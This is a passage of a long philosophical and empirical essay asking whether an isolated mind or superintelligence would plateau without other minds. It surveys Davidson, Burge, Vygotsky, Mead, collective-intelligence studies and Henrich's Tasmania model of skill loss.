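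His second argument is about error. If I expect to find a coin in my pocket and there isn't one, I am surprised, which involves realising that my earlier belief was false. Davidson held that any creature with beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise. It must therefore have the concept of a belief as something that can be true or false, and so some idea of a world that doesn't depend on what it believes. People who talk to each other clearly have that idea, because they can disagree about the same thing. The last step is the claim that a creature can get the idea only by communicating. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show this, though he couldn't think of anywhere else the idea could come from.

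Davidson offered an analogy instead of a proof. A person bolted to the ground could see which direction an object was in but often couldn't tell how far away it was. But a person who isn't bolted down can walk somewhere else and look again without anyone's help. A lone creature can likewise see a table from two sides, touch it and bump into it in the dark. These encounters stimulate different nerves but share a cause, the table. Davidson could reply that somebody still has to group these responses as responses to the same thing. If that is a problem, though, a second creature doesn't obviously solve it, because two people's responses to a table also share other causes, such as the lamp that lights it and the surface that faces them both.

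*Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* concludes that triangulation doesn't remove the ambiguity, and that Davidson's two reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must already have done so. Someone who had always lived alone on an island could easily meet that weaker condition, since he might learn to talk to the first person who landed there.

Davidson himself discusses a good example of a creature that corrects itself alone. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, who hatches on Earth and lives alone, without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats metal in a fire and hammers it into shape. One day he finds a piece that won't bend, tries again more carefully and fails. He paces about, then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, piles much more wood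 on the fire, reheats the metal and hammers it successfully.

Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, Arthur has beliefs and thinks about them, but he objected that Weiss's description assumes what it is supposed to show. He also warned that an explanation in terms of beliefs can be useful without being true. For example, someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wants to hit an aeroplane. But we can explain the missile's path better by the fact that people designed it to destroy aeroplanes. Nobody designed Arthur to build a bigger fire, and the best explanation of what he does is that he found out he was wrong. Davidson's view faces a similar difficulty outside thought experiments, because it implies that dogs have no beliefs, which he accepted.

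Davidson concludes that a mind that never had company has no thoughts. A castaway who once talked with others is much better off, because he already has the idea of an objective world and many concepts he formed in company. It is less clear whether Davidson should say that the castaway can think about an animal only he has ever seen, since no second person has reacted to it. Presumably he can, by placing the animal in the world he once shared with others.

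In one essay, Davidson imagines lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate goes home and writes philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference, but Davidson accepts that it has no thoughts, because he holds that thought depends on a history of learning. If he is right, a lack of history can deprive a creature of thoughts without affecting anything it does. Good defined his machine by what it could do, so Davidson's argument would give us no reason to expect an isolated machine to do less, even if we could no longer say that it was thinking.

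### Burge's arthritis case

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that what a person thinks depends partly on how other people use words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* presents his example of Bert, who has many true beliefs about arthritis but also believes that he has it in his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* says that the patient simply gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong. He seems to have meant the same thing by "arthritis" as doctors do, and to have been wrong about the disease.

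Burge then imagined that Bert's body, experiences and inner states are exactly the same, but that he lives among people who use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community, Bert's word doesn't mean arthritis, so when he says that he has arthritis in his thigh, he expresses a different belief, and a true one. Because only the community differs, Burge concluded that the contents of our thoughts depend partly on our community.

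Hilary Putnam had earlier given a similar example without this social element. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes his Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that another substance takes the place of water. In 1750, when nobody knew enough chemistry to tell the two substances apart, people on the two planets would have used the word "water" for different things. The difference comes from what fills the rivers and lakes, so the same could be true of someone who lived alone. The content of thought could therefore depend on the outside world without depending on other minds.

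A common reply to Burge distinguishes two kinds of content. Wide content depends on a thinker's surroundings, while narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker. In both communities Bert worries about the same pain, goes to the doctor and expects the same treatment. Narrow content is meant to capture what these two states of mind have in common. We can think of narrow content as a rule that gives a wide content for each community. For Bert, it gives arthritis in ours and the broader group of ailments in the other.

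A particular narrow content is hard to put into words, because the words we would use get their meanings from our community. But the idea explains why Bert behaves identically in the two cases. McKinsey argues more generally that the conclusion we should draw from Burge's example poses no serious problem for individualism, the view that a person's mental states depend only on that person.

Even if there is no narrow content, Burge's argument doesn't show that thought requires other minds. Bert has thoughts and belongs to a community in both versions of the story. The example shows that changing the community can change *which* thought he has, but not what would happen if he had never had a community. Someone who had always lived alone would have no one else's usage to defer to, so his own habits and surroundings would have to determine what he was thinking about.

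If Bert were shipwrecked before he saw the doctor, he could go on meaning by "arthritis" what doctors at home meant, though nobody would be there to correct him. He might still discover, by comparing his symptoms, that the pains in his thigh and joints had different causes. He would then know more about his illness, even if he went on using the wrong name for it.

### Conversation taken inward

Psychologists and sociologists have reached similar conclusions by studying how children learn to think. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1978) held that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, first between people and later within the child. He called this process internalisation. His example was pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and the mother fetches it, because to her the movement already means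 "that one". Later the baby makes the same movement towards her on purpose, as a gesture.

Vygotsky thought that children first use speech to communicate, then talk aloud to themselves while they work on a problem, and finally do the same silently. On this account, private reasoning is a conversation in which one person has taken over both parts. For example, a child who has often heard an adult ask "What comes next?" can ask and answer the question alone.

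The American philosopher George Herbert Mead gave a similar account in *Mind, Self, and Society*, which editors compiled after his death from students' notes and unpublished manuscripts. He started from the "conversation of gestures", in which each animal adjusts to the beginning of the other's movement, as two dogs do when they circle before a fight. He thought a mind forms when an individual begins to carry on this exchange with itself. A person about to say something can then respond to it as a listener would, and change it before speaking. Mead called the attitudes a person has taken over from others the "me", and the person's response to them the "I".

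Vygotsky's observations mostly support a causal claim about how human children come to reason. Mead went further. The New World Encyclopedia's *George Herbert Mead* quotes him as saying that an individual mind "can exist only in relation to other minds with shared meanings". EBSCO's *George Herbert Mead* quotes the sociologist George Ritzer, who reads him as holding that a thinking, self-conscious individual is logically impossible without a prior social group. But people learning to reason by conversing doesn't show that no creature could learn in another way. Arthur had nobody to imitate, and a failed experiment might have taught him to question his own expectations. To rule this out, Mead would need a further argument like Davidson's second one, which is missing a step.

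If Mead was right, a mind that never had company could never begin to reason, because it would have no conversation to internalise, but a mind that lost its company would already have learned to play both parts. Internalisation therefore fits dependence on a many-minds structure better than dependence on outside minds that are still there. A castaway scientist can raise the objections her colleagues used to make, and perhaps invent new ones, but she can't ask them what they have noticed since she left. How far simulated partners could make up for that is a further question.

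## Intelligence as a property of groups

A group can draw on what several people have noticed, but that doesn't by itself make it more intelligent than its members. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, give an exact condition. A group shows collective intelligence on a task when

the group's result > the best result of any member working alone

Suppose three friends take a ten-question quiz separately and score 4, 5 and 9. They then take a similar quiz together and score 8. This beats their average of 6, but the best of them would probably have scored higher alone. The group would show collective intelligence only if it scored 10, more than its best member did.

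Li and colleagues also require that no one has fixed the group's roles in advance, because they wanted to know whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously on a social network of AI agents (it did not). This requirement would exclude hospitals and navies, so a general definition should omit it.

A group can meet the definition without anybody having a new idea. If one friend knows all five history answers on a quiz and another knows all five science answers, each scores 5 alone and they score 10 together. But one person who had studied both subjects would also score 10. A group is much harder to replace with one well-informed person if its members reach answers together that none of them would have found alone.

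Many studies compare groups only with their average member. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of students on abstract puzzles. The students averaged 69% right alone and 80% in pairs. Judging by the spread of the scores, the better member of a randomly matched pair would get roughly 78–81% alone, so the pairs may have gained little beyond adopting the better member's answers.

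### A calculation shared by a crew

The American anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how a US Navy crew navigates, and described it in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). When the ship is close to land, the crew works out its position every few minutes, typically every three:

1. A recorder tells two sailors, one on each side of the ship, which landmarks to sight and when.
2. Each sailor points a telescopic sight at a landmark and reads off its bearing, which is its direction in degrees from north.
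3. The recorder writes down the bearings and passes them to a plotter.
4. The plotter draws a line through each landmark on the chart at the reported bearing. The ship must be somewhere on every line, so it is where the lines cross.
5. The plotter predicts where the ship will be next time, and the crew chooses new landmarks.

The sailors at the sights take the bearings and the plotter works on the chart, so the crew calculates the ship's position without any one member carrying out the whole calculation.

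We could say that the crew is intelligent, or that it consists of intelligent people with good tools. The tools certainly make the work much easier. For example, a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship's speed in knots is the number of yards it covers in three minutes divided by 100. A navigator who measures 1,500 yards on the chart can drop two zeros and get 15 knots. Hutchins points out that this replaces a hard task with an easy one, without making anyone better at arithmetic. The chart also contains the work of surveyors who may have died long before the voyage.

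Far from land, where there is less hurry, one navigator can do the whole job. Near land, the job needs a crew because one person can't run between both sides of the ship and the chart table every three minutes, not because the calculation is too difficult for one mind. The crew therefore meets the definition of collective intelligence, but a single machine with several cameras and a fast processor could do the same work.

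Hutchins's best evidence for intelligence in the crew as a whole comes from an emergency. The ship lost the use of its gyrocompass, which had given bearings from true north directly. The crew now had to add four numbers for each landmark: its angle from the bow, the heading on the magnetic compass, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, and a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north. If these were 40°, 300°, 2° and 14°, the bearing would be 356°. At first the men did the sums in different orders and kept getting in each other's way. After several dozen bearings, they had settled into an efficient division of the work that nobody had planned, because each man had adjusted to what the others were giving him.

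We could also accurately describe this as several people adjusting to one another. But nobody had become better at arithmetic, so we have to look at how the crew divided up the sums to explain why the work became easier, and in that sense the improvement belonged to the crew.

The Sumerian accounting system is a less clear case, because Evans and colleagues don't name a task on which it was more intelligent than its scribe. The system was better at keeping track of a whole city's grain, because one scribe couldn't visit every granary. But if the task is understanding the city's economy, the scribe's ignorance doesn't show that the system understood any more than he did.

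### A general factor for groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others, as individuals do. They proposed a c factor, or "collective intelligence", as the group counterpart of g. But c compares groups with other groups, not with their own members, so the group with the highest c score could do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

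In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks. They brainstormed, solved abstract puzzles, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Scores on these five tasks correlated at 0.28 on average, and one factor, c, accounted for 43% of the variation. A group's c score correlated at 0.52 with how well it then played draughts against a computer. In a second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, the first factor accounted for almost the same share of the variation.

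The members' own test scores seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across both studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the highest scorer. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures could account for about 2% and 4% of the differences between groups, respectively. Groups did better when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and worse when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the emotion test.

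The 43% is less impressive than it looks, because five tasks that all correlate at 0.28 would give a first component that explains about 42% of the variance, and five unrelated tasks would give 20%. The c factor also correlated unevenly with the tasks, at 0.86 with the puzzles, 0.80 with typing and only 0.38 with brainstorming, so it accounted for about 14% of the variance in brainstorming scores.

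Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and made a similar objection. They found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many group tasks, and suspected that some groups weren't trying. A group that makes little effort will do badly on every task, so scores on different tasks will correlate even if groups have no general ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misinterpreted the evidence and that the data didn't support the low-effort explanation.

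Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, disputed the claim that members' intelligence matters little. In three studies with 106 groups, they found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this figure and 2%.

Woolley and several co-authors then pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported strong support for a general factor (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*). How members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by individual skill and then the make-up of the group. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, almost the same as in 2010. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies were the researchers' own, and that the analysis left out published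 studies by others, most of which had reached different conclusions.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) searched more widely in *g versus c* and found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the c factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. The independent researchers often used different tasks, so this needn't mean that anyone did poor work. Rowe, Hattie and Hester also found that c correlated at 0.26 with performance on further group tasks, while average IQ correlated at only 0.06. But the IQ figure came from just five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28, which would make average IQ about as good a predictor as c.

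The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Blanchard and colleagues gave pairs of people problems with one right answer each, and found a correlation of 0.65 between individual and collective intelligence, though similar abstract puzzles appeared in both measures, which may have raised the figure. When an answer is easy to check, one clever member can find it and show the others why it is right. But when a group types a long text together against the clock, it has to divide up the work and then fit the parts together, so how well its members cooperate could easily matter more than how clever they are.

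Evans and colleagues cite the 2010 experiments to support their view that intelligence comes from interaction among distinct perspectives. But the c factor is a single quantity, and they deny that intelligence is one. Someone could accept all of Woolley's findings, including the c factor, and still rank minds on one scale, with teams on it instead of people.

Other analyses provide evidence against a single number for groups. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted their 29 groups better than one. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies, the same number as in the 2021 analysis, and favoured a hierarchy with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning. So even researchers who support a general factor now think one number leaves something out. These findings make groups look more like individuals, whose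 abilities also correlate without being identical.

### When groups beat their best member

More than 80 years of research on whether groups outperform individuals has produced conflicting results, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals*. Some groups beat even their strongest member, while in other studies working together reduced the number of creative ideas. *The Task Space* therefore catalogues 102 tasks from earlier experiments by their features, which help predict when a team will outperform individuals.

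In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found that groups of three, four or five people needed fewer attempts to solve a code than the best of the same number of people working separately. In the code, ten letters stood for the ten digits. Participants proposed sums in letters, received the answers in letters and tried to work out the code. The definition requires this comparison with the best individual, and the groups could not have won just by copying their best member.

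Another result comes from the selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? Most people choose E and 4, or just E. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

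David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to students in 1998. Only 3 of 32 individuals (9%) solved it, compared with 15 of 20 groups of five or six (75%). Perhaps each successful group happened to include someone who already knew the answer. But if each person has a 9% chance of solving the task, the chance that at least one of five people will is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

and for six people it is about 0.43. Even if every group had adopted the right answer whenever a member had it, fewer than half should have succeeded. Discussion therefore seems to have led some groups to an answer that none of their members would have found alone. The samples were small, though a success rate of about 10% for individuals is typical of other studies.

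In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a theory of why discussion helps so much. They propose that reasoning evolved for argument, so that people could persuade others and judge others' arguments. This would account for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for reasons to believe what one already believes. The habit would be a serious flaw if reasoning had evolved to help individuals correct their own beliefs, but someone trying to persuade others has good reason to collect points for one side, as a lawyer does. Listeners have good reason to be more critical, to avoid being misled.

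According to this argumentative theory, a person reasoning alone produces one-sided arguments that nobody checks. In a group whose members disagree but want the right answer, each person argues for one view and the others look for its weak points. The theory also predicts that discussion will do little good, and may do harm, when everyone agrees at the start, because everybody then adds arguments for the same side and the group becomes more confident. Hutchins had seen something similar in computer simulations, where group members who communicated heavily from the beginning quickly settled on a shared interpretation and could keep it despite contrary evidence.

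The claim about evolution is hard to test, and reasoning may well have evolved for more than one purpose. Finding that people are better at criticising others than themselves would support the theory's account of how reasoning works today, but wouldn't show how it got that way. The theory is also about humans. Machines didn't evolve to win arguments, so they might not share the bias, although a machine that learned from human arguments might.

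Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the difference between producing and judging arguments in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they judged explanations they thought were other people's, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

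The participants in this experiment could already find the fault without anyone else's criticism, and they did so once they thought the argument was somebody else's. This favours the view that intelligence depends on a many-minds structure over the view that it depends on outside minds.

### Diversity and ability

Confirmation bias isn't the only reason why a lone thinker might get stuck. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem which, they said, shows that a diverse group can outperform a group of the ablest individuals. The theorem treats a problem as a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and makes these assumptions:

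- One solution is better than all the others.
- Each solver starts from some solution and improves it until stuck, and never makes it worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, some available type of solver can improve on it.
- One type of solver is better on average than every other type.

Group members take turns improving a solution. Each starts where the last one stopped and improves it as far as she can, until nobody can improve it further. According to the theorem, if the pool of solvers is large enough, there is some group size at which a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individual solvers.

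Suppose there are four solutions, worth 0, 6, 8 and 10, and two types of solver, Ann and Ben:

| Value of the starting solution | Value Ann reaches | Value Ben reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Ann averages 9 and Ben averages 7. Pairing Ann with a copy of herself doesn't help, because the copy gets stuck at 6 too. But Ann and Ben together always reach 10, because Ben can improve the one solution where Ann gets stuck. The pair does better than its best member, so it is collectively intelligent by the strict definition.

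The proof extends this idea to large groups. A large enough random group will almost certainly contain every type of solver, so some member can improve any solution short of the best, and the group eventually finds the best one. If the pool is much larger still, it contains enough copies of the best type of solver to fill the whole group of top performers, and that group gets stuck wherever any one of its members would.

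In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that Hong and Page's published theorem needs an extra assumption, and argued that the repaired theorem adds little to its assumptions. The "best" group loses because it has identical members, and the random group wins because the assumptions guarantee that someone in it can always make progress. She also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the advantages of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this last point in 2019, with simulations in which diversity did explain the advantage. But in the same year Singer, Patrick Grim and others found that groups of the best performers can win when the problem is less random, meaning that a method that works well on one part of it tends to work well on others.

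Thompson is right that the theorem can't show that diverse committees outperform expert ones in real life. We would have to check whether real problems and people fit its assumptions. Ben helps only because he can do something useful that Ann can't. A third person who got stuck everywhere would be just as different from Ann but wouldn't help. Still, the example explains how somebody who is worse on average can improve a group, which a ranking of individuals by ability wouldn't show.

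The solvers in the theorem could be different methods that one person tries in turn, rather than separate people. If Ann learned how Ben gets from the solution worth 6 to the one worth 10, she would always reach the best solution and no longer need him. But she might never have thought of his method if she hadn't met him.

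## Population size, isolation and the growth of skill

A method like Ben's outlives him only if somebody learns it before he dies, and learners make mistakes. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) modelled what happens when people pass on skills this way over many generations. His model is the best-developed account of how isolation could stop or even reverse the growth of skills, and he used it to explain the archaeology of Tasmania.

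### Tasmania

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot, when land still joined it to Australia. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, the Tasmanians whom Europeans met in the eighteenth century had only about 24 kinds of tool, and hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

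Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their tools after the sea rose. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones vanish around the same time, although one archaeologist suspects that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that Tasmanians had never fished. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

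Henrich disputes the suggestion that Tasmanians gave up things because they weren't worth the trouble in a cold, windy place. He points to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar climate and also hunted seals, yet had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn capes. They had also stayed in contact with larger populations to the north. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so he looks for an explanation in the number of people each group could learn from.

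### The model

Suppose N people make fishing nets, and we give each of them a number for how well they do it. (This is a scalar for one craft, not for intelligence.) Every learner copies the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most of the learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Two quantities describe the copying:

- α (alpha) is how far the most common result falls short of the original.
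- β (beta) measures how much the results vary from one learner to another.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Because of that tail, the average result is 0.577β above the most common one. The change in average skill per generation then follows in three steps:

1. The best of N people is, on average, β × ln N above the group's average. (The natural logarithm, ln N, rises by about 0.69 whenever N doubles.)
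2. People who copy the best person fall short of that person by α − 0.577β on average.
3. The change is the gain from choosing the best person minus the loss from copying badly:

change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which gives a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The critical population is about 616 if α is 7 times β, and about 19 if α is 3.5 times β. Suppose nets have the higher ratio and throwing clubs the lower one. A population of 1,000 will get better at making both. If it falls to 100, its nets will get worse every generation while its clubs keep improving. This would explain how Tasmanians could improve their stone tools while losing their bone ones.

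Henrich roughly estimates that Tasmania had 800 people learning any one skill. By his formula, 800 learners can sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.3, and 4,000 learners up to about 8.9. A fall from 4,000 learners to 800 would therefore endanger only the skills with ratios between those two values. Nobody had measured the ratio for bone tools, so we can't tell whether making them was one of the endangered skills.

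With α and β fixed, skill in the formula rises or falls by the same amount in every generation, so it never levels off. It does level off if better versions are harder to copy, so that α grows with skill. For example, if β is 1 and α is always a tenth of the group's average skill, 100 people will level off at a skill of about 52, and 10,000 people at about 98. Isolation lowers the plateau, but a hundredfold increase in population less than doubles it.

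If α is zero, as for a mind that copies itself without the usual loss, the change becomes β(0.577 + ln N), which is positive for every N. Skill no longer declines, and the number of learners affects only how fast it grows. A thousand learners gain about 7.5β per generation and a million gain about 14.4β, so multiplying the learners by a thousand only about doubles the speed.

When α is zero, even a single learner gains 0.577β on average, but only because of the shape of the Gumbel curve. The most common copy is as good as the original, and the curve's long upper tail raises the average above that. With a symmetrical curve, a chain of single learners would drift up and down with no average gain.

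### Experiments with small and large groups

Psychologists can vary the size of a group in a laboratory, which archaeologists studying Tasmania cannot do. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they designed arrowheads or fishing nets. Arrowheads were simple to design. Nets were complex and offered larger rewards, but failed more often. Players could see how well the others had done and copy one person's design. Only the groups of 8 and 16 improved their arrowheads and maintained the quality of their nets.

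Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that their method works only if players aren't influenced by the rest of their group. Derex estimated that a single player had an 80% chance of ending up making only arrowheads. If this chance were independent for each player, the chance that a whole group would give up nets would be 0.8², or 64%, for a pair and 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, for a group of sixteen. The actual results didn't differ significantly from these predictions.

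The larger groups may have kept their nets just because more people were trying to make them. Derex accepts this and says theorists expect group size to matter mainly in this way. Individual players in larger groups were also somewhat more likely to make nets, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, studied how skills pass along chains of people. In each "generation", newcomers could learn either from one person in the generation before or from five. Over ten generations, skill at using an image editor increased in the chains with five teachers but not in those with one. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie difficult knots. Skill then declined over the generations, faster with one teacher than with five. In the last generation of both experiments, everyone who had five teachers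 was more skilled than everyone who had one.

A larger group can help its members in ways besides letting them copy the best person. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave 80 students 12 minutes each to work on a 100-piece jigsaw. The students formed ten chains of four generations. In half the chains, each student could see one half-finished puzzle from the generation before, and in the other half, three. Students in later generations connected more pieces than those in earlier ones only when they could see three puzzles, apparently because they combined what different people had worked out.

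Caldwell and Millen ran a similar experiment with paper aeroplanes in 2010 and found that it made no difference whether people could watch one, two or three others. Kempe and Mesoudi suggest that this is because combining two good aeroplane designs may produce a bad one, whereas combining two half-finished jigsaws nearly always helps. Kempe and Mesoudi's own result needs some caution, because they had only five chains of each kind.

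Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that groups could produce more complex virtual objects than any isolated individual could. That meets the strict definition of collective intelligence. But a group of five does five times as much work as one person in the same time. To show that the result requires several minds and not just more work, an experimenter would have to give the lone person five times as long and let that person keep the best result.

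More contact isn't always better, either. *Divide and conquer*, a study of population fragmentation, reports that the most fragmented populations invented a variety of things but couldn't maintain complex ones. Complexity was greatest at intermediate levels of fragmentation, where people shared enough to avoid losing skills but stayed separate enough to try different things. Two populations of the same size can therefore reach very different levels of complexity.

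### The dispute over real toolkits

The laboratory results show that group size can matter, but whether it explains what happened in Tasmania or anywhere else in prehistory is much more controversial.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object first to the assumption that everybody copies the best person. In simulations, population size makes no difference to skill when learners copy only their parents or whatever is most common, and it matters only within a certain range when they copy people at random. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues add that people can make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more.

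The anthropologist Dwight Read had made a similar objection to the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replied that the assumption works against his own conclusion. Real learners often can't find or recognise the best person, so real populations should lose skills more easily than his imaginary one. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, add that people usually learn from their parents first and then from anybody who is clearly better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, most people say they learnt their skills from a parent, but boys learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters.

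Henrich's 2004 paper had already considered the case in which only a fraction p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. He found that the change per generation shrinks to p times its former size, but the critical population stays the same. This result assumes that children copy their parents without loss. If they copy their parents as badly as they copy anyone else, the critical population has to be larger, because the learners who copy the best person must make up for everyone's mistakes.

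The other main objection concerns Tasmania. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of object that we know Tasmanians stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Long after they gave up bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and performed many songs and dances, all of which are probably harder to learn. The model instead predicts that the hardest skills disappear first.

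Henrich and colleagues saved their discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on one case. They pointed out that a tool may belong to a larger package. A bowstring is simpler than a bow, but people who forget how to make bowstrings have no use for bows. Bone points might likewise have been the easy part of making warm clothes. This is possible, but it means the bone points themselves are poor evidence for the model.

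Comparisons between societies haven't settled whether population size affects skill. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two found that population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues replied that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test at all. They also said that the negative studies counted the people in a particular band or village, when they should have counted everyone who shared knowledge. Many of the groups in these studies traded constantly with their neighbours, and several in northern California even used the same shell money. The population figures were also unreliable. The North Foothills Yokuts number 360 in one source and 3,900 in another.

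These are good reasons to distrust the negative results, but they also make the theory harder to test, because researchers have rarely measured how many people shared knowledge. The theory has better support among farmers and herders. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 such groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages. Collard also co-wrote the critical 2016 paper, so the disagreement is partly about which societies the theory fits. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Read (2012) rejects the theory for Tasmania, Arctic hunter-gatherers and the fishing peoples of Oceania. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, his answer to Henrich's reply, he finds no fault with the mathematics but objects to applying it to hunter-gatherers' tools.

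The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. In October 2016, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues wrote in *Reply to Henrich et al* that they had never denied that population size matters to cultural evolution. They objected to archaeologists using it to explain the prehistoric record. Henrich and colleagues agree that climate and other conditions matter too. It is therefore reasonable to accept that a small pool of learners can hold skills back, but not to treat Tasmania as a proven example.

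### What transfers to machines

In Henrich's model, skills decline because people die and their successors have to rebuild each skill by watching and guessing. A good record can reduce this loss. Henrich and colleagues mention a sophisticated weaving technique that disappeared from Tonga after Europeans arrived. People later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen, with no living weaver to teach them.

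A computer program can preserve skill much better than a tattered specimen can, because it can copy its files exactly. In the model, exact copying makes both α and β zero. Skill then never declines, but it never grows either, because no copy is better than the original. For its skill to grow, an isolated machine would still need some source of variation, such as trying changes to its own methods.

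The variation in the formula can also come from a single mind. Suppose one mind makes N attempts to improve a method, with the same α and β as before, and keeps the best. The expected change is again −α + β(0.577 + ln N), as if N learners had made one attempt each. If the mind also keeps its old method whenever all the new attempts are worse, its skill can't decline. People work this way too, but time limits how many attempts they can make. A fast machine could make far more, and each round might take minutes instead of a human generation.

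This substitution works only if the machine can tell which attempt is best. That is easy with fishing nets, because anyone can count the fish, but much harder with a philosophical argument or a plan for twenty years of research. The attempts also have to differ in useful ways. A thousand attempts that all miss the same thing may be little more useful than one, just as a copy of Ann was no help to Ann.

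Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a similar conclusion from another model of cultural evolution, in an online discussion of social learning and AI. He argued that in that model, humans need to learn from one another because their brains are limited in size and their lives are short. The resources a human brain needs grow faster than its size, whereas he thought that those an AI system needs grow only in proportion to its size. An AI system also needn't age or die, so it doesn't have to pass knowledge across lifetimes as people do. Shah therefore expected that optimising AI systems to learn on their own would be better.

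Shah may be too optimistic about cost, because developers usually train larger models on more data, so the total cost of training tends to rise faster than the size of the model. Machines also have finite memory and time, but their limits differ from ours, so a human society's need for many learners is poor evidence that a machine would need them too. If an isolated superintelligence did plateau, the cause would have to be something other than the loss of skills between generations.

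Shah added that in practice he did expect AI to learn socially, because that lets it use the knowledge people have already built up. A machine that later lost contact with everyone would keep that knowledge and, unlike the Tasmanians, wouldn't have to teach it again to each new generation.

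## The argument that an isolated superintelligence would plateau

Keeping what people already know is different from adding to it. Someone who expects an isolated superintelligence to plateau needn't claim that it would forget anything, only that it would run out of what it needs in order to learn more. The argument goes like this:

1. A mind keeps improving only while it meets new problems, gets new information and finds out about its mistakes.
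2. Other minds supply all of these.
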